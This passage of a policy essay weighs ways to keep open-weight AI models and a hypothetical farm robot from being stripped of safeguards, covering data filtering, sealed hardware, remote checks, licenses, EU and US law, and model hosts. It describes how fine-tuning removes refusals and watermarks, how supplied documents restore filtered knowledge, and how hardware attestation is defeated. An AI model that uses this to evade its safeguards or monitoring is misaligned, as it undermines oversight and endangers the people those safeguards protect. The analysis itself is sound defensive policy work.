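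Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions before anyone tampered with the models. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A grower who retrained a filtered robot on squash photographs would therefore be unlikely to remove this protection by accident.

Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. The harmless stand-in material and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would require willing experts. That would stop most amateurs, but a well-funded group could do the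 work once and post the retrained model for everyone else.

### Later tests of filtering

Filtering whole documents out of training data is crude, since a useful article may contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

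Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry about filtering, that a model must know something about a subject to recognize and refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so a developer can both filter the data and train the model to refuse.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring the model's predictions of such papers back to the level of an unfiltered model:

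| Weights in the model | Filtering alone (tokens) | Filtering and suppression (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

The ratio rises encouragingly with size, but two million tokens is only a few hundred research papers. The gap between these figures and the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* probably comes mostly from the choice of test. Predicting the wording of medical papers is easier than answering specialist questions, and a model trained on plenty of biology can soon learn to do it. Suppression also had less effect on medical questions. By the end of the longest attacks, the suppressed models did no worse on them than models with token filtering alone.

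Developers can also filter the training data of specialist biology models, which learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warned that people may be able to recover the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model or extracting information from its internal activity. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to three billion weights made them worse at modeling viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models.

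Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues report that one version of it was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also report that developers often publish too little about their filtering for others to make precise comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless rates control of the training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit with full access to the model, which measures the danger but does not reduce it.

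### Why filtering suits facts better than behavior

Leaving documents out of a model's training data can keep it from learning how to make a toxic agent, because the method consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and are hard to guess. Honesty is harder to produce this way. Any model that has read novels, court reports and email has seen thousands of lies, and a model with no concept of lying would be bad at spotting fraud. Caution is no easier, because a robot that can drive up to a crate can also drive into a person.

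Experiments support this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic text removed. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that tendencies such as toxicity, or going along with harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge, so there is little for a filter to remove. Filtering is also difficult in subjects where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

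A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the filtered subject and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. A robot with a search tool and a network connection could find such documents itself.

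The user would still have to find the right document, and might then have little need for the model. But a novice could use the model to explain the document, fill in its gaps and work out why an attempt failed. The same weakness helps honest owners. If filtering has removed too much toxicology from the robot's model, a grower whose dog has been poisoned by weedkiller can show the model the product's safety sheet.

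Better general reasoning could weaken the protection further. A filter can remove a recipe, but the model still learns the chemistry that explains why the recipe works and may be able to reconstruct some steps. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred knowledge from information scattered across their training data, and say it is unclear whether more capable models need more extensive filtering. The language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion weights, and their developers did not train them to compete with the best models of their size, so the results are weak evidence about a model that can work on a chemistry problem for hours.

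For owners, filtering is the least intrusive limit discussed here. The grower can still repair the robot, inspect the weights, retrain the model and use it offline forever. The drawback is that filtering may also remove useful knowledge. "Pathogen", one of the terms that could get a document removed, is common in writing about potato blight. A farm robot's developer would need the more careful second stage throughout training, or the model might lack information about the diseases the robot is supposed to spot. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't change the unfiltered models already in circulation.

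### How a machine checks its own software

Sealed hardware can protect behavior as well as knowledge. This protection starts with signed software. The maker runs the software through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash. The maker then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the company. The robot contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one.

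Secure boot applies this check every time the machine starts:

1. The processor runs a small program called the boot ROM, which the factory has built permanently into the chip.
2. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next program, the boot loader, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the robot's control software and the file containing the model's weights.

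If a check fails, the robot won't start, or starts only in a repair mode. A grower who retrains the model can copy the new weights to the robot's storage, but the robot won't load them because the weights have no valid signature. The system depends on the boot ROM, because no earlier program checks it.

Signatures prevent alteration, but they don't stop anyone from reading the weights. To prevent that, the maker can encrypt the file and keep the decryption key inside the chip. The chip releases the key only after secure boot has succeeded, and it decrypts the weights in a protected part of memory. This works like the DVD player with a key inside it, except that the key is in silicon, where it is much harder to find than in a program.

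Attestation lets the robot prove to somebody else what software it is running. During startup, the chip records the fingerprint of each program it loads. A server sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a key unique to that chip. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. The random number prevents the robot from replaying an answer it gave before the owner modified it.

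Attestation by itself doesn't stop the owner from changing anything. The grower could run a modified model as long as the robot accurately reported the change to an insurer or a farm worker's phone. Secure boot is more restrictive, but most desktop computers that have it let their owners turn it off or add their own keys, and some phones let an owner install another operating system after erasing the data. A maker who offers no such option puts robot owners in the same position as TiVo's customers, who could edit the software but not run the edited version on the machine they bought.

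### How long consoles have held out

Game consoles are the best long-running test of sealed hardware. Their makers want to stop piracy and cheating, but millions of customers have the machine at home and plenty of time to tamper with it.

The results have varied widely. Sony released the PlayStation 3 in 2006, and by early 2011 hackers had worked out its private signing key because Sony had reused a number that it should have chosen at random for each signature. Anyone could then sign software as if they were Sony. The Nintendo Switch's protection lasted about a year. In April 2018 researchers published a flaw in its boot ROM, which cannot be rewritten, so Nintendo could fix the flaw only in newly made consoles.

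Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted attack for far longer. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls the first successful attack on its boot ROM, after 12 years. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* explains that the attack briefly disturbed the chip's power supply at two precise moments during startup, which made the chip misread its instructions. Gaasedelen gained control of the protected security processor and could then decrypt the console's internal software. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original version of the console and is too complicated for widespread use.

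The Xbox One probably lasted because of both good engineering and Microsoft's treatment of hobbyists. From 2016 Microsoft let owners switch the console into a developer mode and run their own programs, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack it. Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux but removed the option in April 2010, and the console's security collapsed within a year. The hackers who presented the signing flaw argued that Linux had kept skilled people content. They had an interest in blaming Sony, but the two cases suggest that an approved way to modify a machine can help protect the parts that stay locked.

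Twelve years is longer than most consoles stay on sale, but many tractors still work after 25. Farm equipment can also be hacked. In August 2022 a researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated full control of the touchscreen computer used in some Deere tractors, and ran a farm-themed version of the video game *Doom* on it. The work took months and required taking the hardware apart.

Physical access has also been enough to defeat processors designed for much more sensitive work. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that they could intercept the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that Intel's server chips use for attestation, so a tampered machine could pass as one running approved software. On AMD's chips, they recovered signing keys from software running in protected memory. The chip companies replied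 that their designs were not meant to resist physical attacks. That may be acceptable in a guarded data center, but the grower keeps the robot in a shed and has physical access to it.

Hardware locks remain useful despite these attacks, since owners usually have to repeat an attack on each machine. A lock loses that advantage if it depends on a secret shared by every machine, as the PlayStation 3's did. Makers can reduce the risk by giving each robot its own keys.

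### Controls built into AI chips

Governments are interested in similar mechanisms for the powerful chips that train and run the largest models. The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to detect chips smuggled to China. It concerns exported chips, so it would not restrict a grower in Ohio, but it could lead to chips that someone other than their owner can control.

A location check can use the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The chip's distance from the server can't be more than:

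speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

An answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting its key. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 25 thousandths of a second to answer a server in Singapore. Real networks add delays, but the checks can still tell most countries apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

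*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic inspections, so the Act would not necessarily put anything new inside a chip. Exporters would have to report signs of tampering. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, possibly as late as four years after enactment. Rehman makes a good objection to "periodic" inspections, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the chips back in time.

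The committee vote on the Chip Security Act was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill and had received the last approval they needed from a committee chair. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

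The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and verification of that license before the chip could connect.

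Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, published its objection to remote controls in August 2025. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch, which lets someone else disable a chip remotely, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Nvidia's chips run hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so an attacker who controlled the switch could do enormous damage. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip.

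Nvidia loses sales when governments restrict exports, but its argument against a kill switch is sound. The argument is much less persuasive against a location check that the owner knows about and that can't turn the chip off. Foster's license falls between the two. If a chip without a license only lost its connection, the owner could still use it on its own. If the chip stopped working, the licensing authority would have a kill switch, and a thief or a hostile government might eventually get control of it too.

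### Why a sealed robot cannot protect a published model

If the robot's model is open-weight, even a boot ROM that nobody breaks for 20 years can't protect the toxic-agent refusal. The lock keeps an altered model off the robot, but a person can get the original file elsewhere, remove the refusal and ask the model about poison without using the robot.

Slowing near people is different because the danger comes from the robot itself. A copy of the model on a laptop can't run over a farm worker, even if someone has trained the slowing out of it. Sealing the robot therefore protects the safeguard even if the maker posts the weights online. Publishing them would also let outsiders study the robot's behavior.

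In principle, chips could be designed to run only models with an approved signature. This would work only if nearly every capable chip had the check, and the millions of graphics cards people already own don't. It would also be hard to design a chip that recognizes a model, since the chip receives only long lists of numbers to multiply, much as it does for a video game or a weather forecast. Whoever approved the models would have more power over local AI than any existing repair restriction gives a tractor maker over tractors, and the benefit would have to be very large to justify that.

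Sealed hardware protects the knowledge in a model only if the maker keeps every usable copy sealed. The maker can never publish the weights, let them leak from its own offices, or build on a model that others have published.

### Refusing service to modified machines

A maker can also let owners change whatever they like but refuse to provide services to modified systems. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help reveal smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes joining the monitoring program as a condition of official partner status. The chips would still work for a company that refused, but the company would lose a valuable relationship with its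 supplier.

For years, console makers have cut individual owners off from online services for modifying their consoles or declining updates. In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360 consoles from its online service, up to a million by press estimates. They could still play games offline. When Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3, owners could keep it by declining the update, but they could no longer use Sony's online network.

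For the farm robot, the maker could withhold new weed-recognition models, crop-disease alerts or access to a shared map of the fields. Owners would keep their property and could modify it, but modification would cost them something. A grower who thinks only about money will leave the robot alone if:

chance of detection × value of the lost services > benefit of the modification

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the services are worth $1,500 a year and the maker detects half of all modifications. The expected loss from modifying the robot is then $750. That would deter a grower who would pay $300 a year to be rid of the operator check, but not one who could save $4,000 in wages by leaving the robot unattended. The second grower's workers may be in the most danger.

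Attestation makes detection more reliable, because without it the owner can program the robot to report that nothing has changed. But it proves only which software the robot is running, so it can't reveal that someone has taped a photograph of an attentive operator in front of the camera. Remote checks also can't detect changes or withhold anything if the owner never connects the robot, which makes them particularly weak against a person who wants an offline model for a crime.

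Makers should also keep sending safety fixes to every altered robot that can use them, and withhold only conveniences. If a grower retrains a robot's model to pick squash and the robot then stops receiving safety updates, its brakes may keep a fault that the maker has fixed in every other robot, and a farm worker could be hurt.

### Privacy, lock-in and abandoned products

A remote check gives the maker information about the owner, at a minimum that a particular robot was switched on and connected at a certain time. Many makers would be tempted to also collect its location, hours of work and crop yields, which could interest seed companies, lenders and neighboring farms. The check requires very little of this data. Cryptographers have designed forms of attestation that would let the robot prove its software is on the approved list without revealing its serial number. Protecting privacy this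 way would make it harder for the maker to ban a particular machine.

Remote checks can also lock owners into one company's products. Some banking apps will not run on phones whose owners have replaced the manufacturer's version of Android, even when the replacement is GrapheneOS, a version built for stronger security. The check tests whether the software is officially approved, which is easier to measure than whether it is safe. A robot maker could similarly refuse to connect a robot that has a working camera from another company, and describe this as protection against tampering. The owner's best defense is a choice of services, because one maker's refusal matters much less if independent companies can supply maps and disease alerts.

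A company that can refuse service may go further and disable the product. In May 2025, Nintendo changed its US user agreement to say it could make a console permanently unusable if the owner broke certain rules. Disabling a console takes away property the customer has paid for, and a mistaken ban of this kind does much more damage than one that leaves the console working offline. Bans can also hurt people who modified nothing, such as buyers of secondhand consoles.

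A device that relies on a company's servers can also stop working when the company closes or drops the product. In 2016 Nest, then owned by Google's parent company, shut down the servers behind Revolv, a $300 device for controlling lights and locks, and the device stopped working. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would soon lose their AI. It later chose to release software that let owners run a replacement server themselves.

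Buyers often can't judge this risk in advance. In 2024, FTC staff checked the makers' websites for 184 connected products and, for nearly 89% of them, could not find how long software updates would continue. A robot maker could state a minimum support period and prepare a final update in case it goes out of business. That update could remove the parts rule and every check that needs a server, while keeping the speed limit in the motor controller. Publishing the signing keys would be easier, but it would unlock everything, including the function that slows the robot near people.

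### The three approaches on the farm robot

The table assumes that the robot's model came from an open-weight developer and that the robot spends much of its time without a signal.

| Behavior | Missing knowledge | Sealed hardware | Remote checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing near people | No help, since the robot must recognize people in order to slow down | Strong. A cap in the motor controller works offline, and owners must defeat it one robot at a time | Weak in the field. Losing services may deter some owners |
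| Operator check | No help | Fairly strong against software changes, but a picture or a dummy may fool the camera | Useful against owners who find the check a nuisance, but not against those who save a lot by removing it |
| Toxic-agent refusal | The best of the three if the developer filtered the original model. Supplied documents, retraining or better reasoning can restore the knowledge | Protects only the robot's copy. Anyone can alter the published weights on another computer | Almost no help, because a copy of the model works offline |
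| Maker's parts only | No help | Easy to enforce, but it blocks honest repairs | Easy to enforce, but the grower may be stranded without a signal or after the maker closes |

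## Licenses, liability and laws that bind the person who modifies

None of these limits does much to stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and removing its refusals at home. The alternative to a lock is to leave the model modifiable and hold people responsible for what they change, distribute or do. The Clean Air Act takes this approach with trucks and is enforced mostly against sellers. For AI, the rules are spread across licenses, product law, criminal law and the policies of model-hosting websites.

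### Nvidia's guardrail clause

A developer can license a model on the condition that users keep its safeguards. Nvidia, which publishes many open-weight models, tried this and then largely gave it up.

The June 2024 version of Nvidia's open model license had no such condition (Nvidia, 2024). By April 2025, Nvidia had added a clause that automatically ended all rights under the license for anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a model's safety guardrail. Taken literally, this would have covered the grower who trained a robot on squash photographs and accidentally weakened its refusals. In October, Nvidia (2025) softened the clause to let people remove a guardrail if they replaced it with a "substantially similar" one that suited their use.

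Nvidia (2026) then issued a new license in April with no guardrail condition. Nvidia cannot revoke this license, but users lose it if they sue someone for infringement over the model. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would release future models in four families under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license written for AI. One of the four, Isaac GR00T, is for robots. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), released in August, uses the new license.

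The clause presumably still binds people who use models that Nvidia released under the October 2025 text and has not relicensed. A separate Nvidia community license also forbids bypassing guardrails.

Many other open-weight models never had such a clause. Nvidia's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a catalog page for one of Z.AI's models, lists the MIT License, which lets people change and share a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Some developers restrict uses instead of changes. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, prohibit using them to develop weapons. A use restriction fits the harm better because it covers the poisoner without restricting the security tester, although a poisoner is already breaking laws much more serious than a license.

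### Who could enforce a license

Normally, only the developer could enforce Nvidia's old clause, because it owns the copyright and is the other party to the contract. A person hurt by an altered model could not sue for breach of a license they never signed. The developer would first have to find out about the change, which is unlikely if the model runs offline.

A developer who sued would have two possible claims. One is copyright infringement, since a person whose license has ended no longer has permission to copy the model. That claim depends on whether copyright protects weights, which no court has settled. The other is breach of contract, but the developer would struggle to show what it lost when someone altered a file it was giving away. Nvidia's clause required disputes to go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, which would have little effect on an anonymous uploader in another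 country.

The clause was probably most useful against websites, because a copyright owner can ask a host to take down an infringing file without identifying the person who posted it. By switching to permissive licenses, Nvidia gave up most of its grounds for requesting the removal of altered copies of its newer models.

Nvidia kept the terms that protect it. Under the October 2025 license and its April 2026 replacement, users must cover the company's costs if a third party makes a claim over their use of a model. This may encourage businesses to be careful, but victims gain nothing from it.

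EU law gives developers another reason to drop guardrail clauses. Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-source models can avoid some paperwork if their license lets people freely use, change and share the model. The European Commission (2025) reads the right to modify as a right to make alterations without payment "or other restrictions." It still allows proportionate safety terms that limit use in dangerous applications. Those terms could probably include a ban on using a model for weapons, but might not include a ban on changing its refusals.

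### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A website that only hosts someone else's model is not its provider.

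The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model takes on these duties, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines do. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original training's computing power as an indication of such a change.

A common estimate of training compute is:

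6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Suppose the farm robot's model has eight billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens' worth of squash photographs would take the grower 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Reaching the threshold would take 500,000 times as much training.

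If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Even the lower figure would still be nearly 70,000 times the grower's compute.

This is reasonable for squash, but the threshold also excludes nearly everyone who removes safeguards. Even the longest attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 1/600 of the computing power needed to reach it, and removing refusals generally takes less. Computing power roughly measures how much work someone did on a model, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the result is.

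The Commission could respond that the one-third threshold is only indicative and that a change in systemic risk is part of its main test. That would let it pursue a modifier who made a small but dangerous change to a very capable model. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one-third. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a modifier who relied on the FAQ would have a fair complaint if the Commission later took a different view.

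A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full safety duties for the altered model. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. It expects few modifiers to pass the threshold now and says the rule is mainly for a future in which people use far more computing power to adapt models.

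### Product liability

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the modifier must compensate people who are hurt. The Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume some of what they must prove when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

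Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A modification can be substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment and also increases the risk. The modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part the modification didn't affect.

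Suppose a contractor buys used farm robots, retrains them to work faster and sells them. If the retraining makes a robot stop noticing crouching children and it hits one, the contractor is liable as a manufacturer. If the robot's original battery catches fire, the contractor can point out that the retraining did not cause the fire. Liability for the retraining gives the contractor a good reason to test the model before selling it, and an insurer would probably insist on testing.

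The Directive is less clear about growers who modify their own robots and keep them. They haven't supplied the robots to anyone, so an injured visitor would more likely have to sue for ordinary negligence under national law. Negligence is harder to prove than a defect, though a grower who deliberately turned off the robot's slowing function would have trouble arguing that they took reasonable care.

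The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it does not cover a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the result for free. It does cover a company that builds the altered model into a product and sells it. If a poisoner uses the hobbyist's model, the victim has no claim against the hobbyist under the Directive. The victim would also have difficulty proving causation in any other lawsuit, because the poisoner could have used a different altered model.

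The United States has no federal equivalent. State law governs most injury claims, and in many states a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after the sale. This defense protects a maker that leaves its robot open to changes, which removes one of the better commercial justifications for locking it.

### Machinery rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is the law that most closely fits the farm robot case. Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine is treated as its manufacturer and must show that the affected machine still meets the safety requirements. The Regulation explicitly covers digital modifications. It exempts people who modify their own machines for private use, but not professional users such as commercial growers.

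The definition is narrow, covering only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Training the robot on squash probably wouldn't qualify. Letting it drive at full speed near people might, if the grower then had to add a fence with sensors that stopped the robot when someone entered.

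In July 2026 the EU simplified how this law interacts with the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, AI in machinery products now has to meet only that sector's safety rules. Those rules suit the slowing function, which protects against a physical hazard as a blade guard does. They suit the toxic-agent refusal less well, because machinery inspectors look for ways a robot could injure someone and have little reason to check what chemistry information it can provide.

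### Duties to keep a mark in place

Some laws require people who modify a model to keep a particular behavior. The main example is adding a provenance mark, a hidden signal that identifies an image, video or recording as AI-generated.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. It applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden marks in the output and offer a free tool for detecting them. If a company licenses its generator, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the marks. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours.

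The contract rule is an alternative to a lock. The licensee can alter everything else, and the company has to act only on changes it knows about. But the rule depends on the company being able to revoke the license and identify the licensee. An open-weight release under the MIT License meets neither condition, and it is unclear how a court would apply the rule to such a release. A 2025 amendment partly addresses this problem. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download in California may not knowingly provide a generator that fails to add the required marks.

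China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, go further. They forbid any person or organization from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels on AI-generated content, or from providing tools or services for doing so. Like the US ban on emissions tampering, the rules cover both the individual and the seller.

These duties are harder to enforce for open-weight models because the marks are generally easy to remove. When separate software adds the mark after the model has made an image, anyone who runs the model can leave that software out. Researchers have therefore tried to train the mark into the weights. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues introduced Stable Signature, which adjusts the last stage of an image generator so that every picture contains a hidden signature. The next year, in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Yuepeng Hu and colleagues showed that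 fine-tuning could remove the signature while keeping the images' quality.

Text watermarks have had similar problems. Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to produce watermarked text without added software, but found that further training on ordinary text removed the watermark. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing methods against common changes by owners, including fine-tuning, compression and blending several models, and concluded that the methods weren't durable.

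An owner may therefore remove the mark unintentionally, just as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. China's rule accounts for this by requiring malice. California's 96-hour period starts only when the company finds out, and it may never find out. Both laws will probably keep marks in the products of large, identifiable companies, where most people encounter AI images, but a person who wants an unmarked fake can still make one.

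### Banning the result

Legislators can also ban models that produce a particular harm, regardless of how the models were modified. They have done this first for sexual abuse images, since altered open-weight models are already the usual tool for generating them.

The UK government included such an offense in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies an AI model designed for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Police would not have to find any images, so the offense can apply before the model has hurt anyone new. It doesn't cover a general image model that could be misused. An amendment would let the government authorize developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can produce such images, since the tests could otherwise be illegal.

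Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and those where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "in the absence of reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards." The ban also applies to organizations that use a system to make the images. The Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely private purposes, so national criminal law governs their conduct.

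It is hard to say whether an open-weight model's safeguard is "effective" under the safeguards test if anyone can remove it in an evening. A strict reading would make nearly every capable open-weight image generator illegal, while a lenient one would accept a refusal that the developer knows people will remove. Regulators could reasonably expect developers to filter abusive and sexual images from the training data and to test what an altered copy can do before releasing the original.

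Bans like these work best when the harmful result is easy to define and has almost no legitimate use. Removing a model's refusal to explain toxic agents is harder to ban this way. US law already makes it a crime to knowingly help someone make a chemical weapon, but a person who posts a model without refusals has usually not helped anyone in particular. A ban on models "designed" to explain toxic agents would miss most altered models, because their makers removed all the refusals at once and may have intended the models for security research or fiction.

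### Hosts

A website that hosts models can act without finding the modifier or going to court. Hugging Face is by far the most important of these sites. It has more than three million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Its owners agreed in September 2026 to sell it to Nvidia for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia will therefore have more influence over altered models as a host than it ever had through its license. Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that the site would continue to support open models from every developer.

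Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It also prohibits sexual content that involves minors or is made without consent. Removing a model's refusals is not itself a violation, so the site has to judge what an uploader designed a model to do. The code-sharing site GitHub has a similar problem, and it considers how a project is configured, documented and marketed, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*.

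Judging models by their marketing is fairer to legitimate users than banning every altered model, but uploaders can change the description. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, described in more neutral terms, and that other accounts still advertised models for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that version.

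Hugging Face's record on sexual images is worse. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics gave the models behind nine prominent image-editing apps on the site one plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. It then set up its own apps to see what people would ask for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize someone. About 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. Visitors to free image-editing apps are not typical of Hugging Face's users, but these apps run on the site itself, where the company has much more control than it has over a downloaded file.

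Politicians responded quickly to the findings. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had found and removed. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites a report that the company considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests the site's apps for this ability. This is a smaller task than scanning every image, and it would let the company find the worst apps without monitoring every user.

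Removal also tends to move models elsewhere. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. Users then organized to save the models by copying them to Hugging Face, as described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A ban by one site is still useful because some people won't follow the files to another site, but it works much better if the other large sites adopt the same rule.

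### Federal review in the United States

A government could also examine a model before its release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give US agencies early access to the most capable models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Nothing made public so far shows that it covers open-weight models, and their developers could decline to take part.

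Export controls have a similar gap, since they generally don't apply to technology that anyone can freely obtain. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted published weights, and the department abandoned the whole rule that May. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* describes a later debate in Washington over banning open-weight models altogether.

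If federal review did cover open-weight models, it would be more useful for them than for closed ones, because published weights can't be recalled. Reviewers could remove the refusals themselves and measure what remained. But review would work only for the original release, since someone who alters a model and posts it has no launch date and no relationship with the government. Many leading open-weight developers are also in China and can publish without U.S. government approval.

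### The objection that liability comes too late

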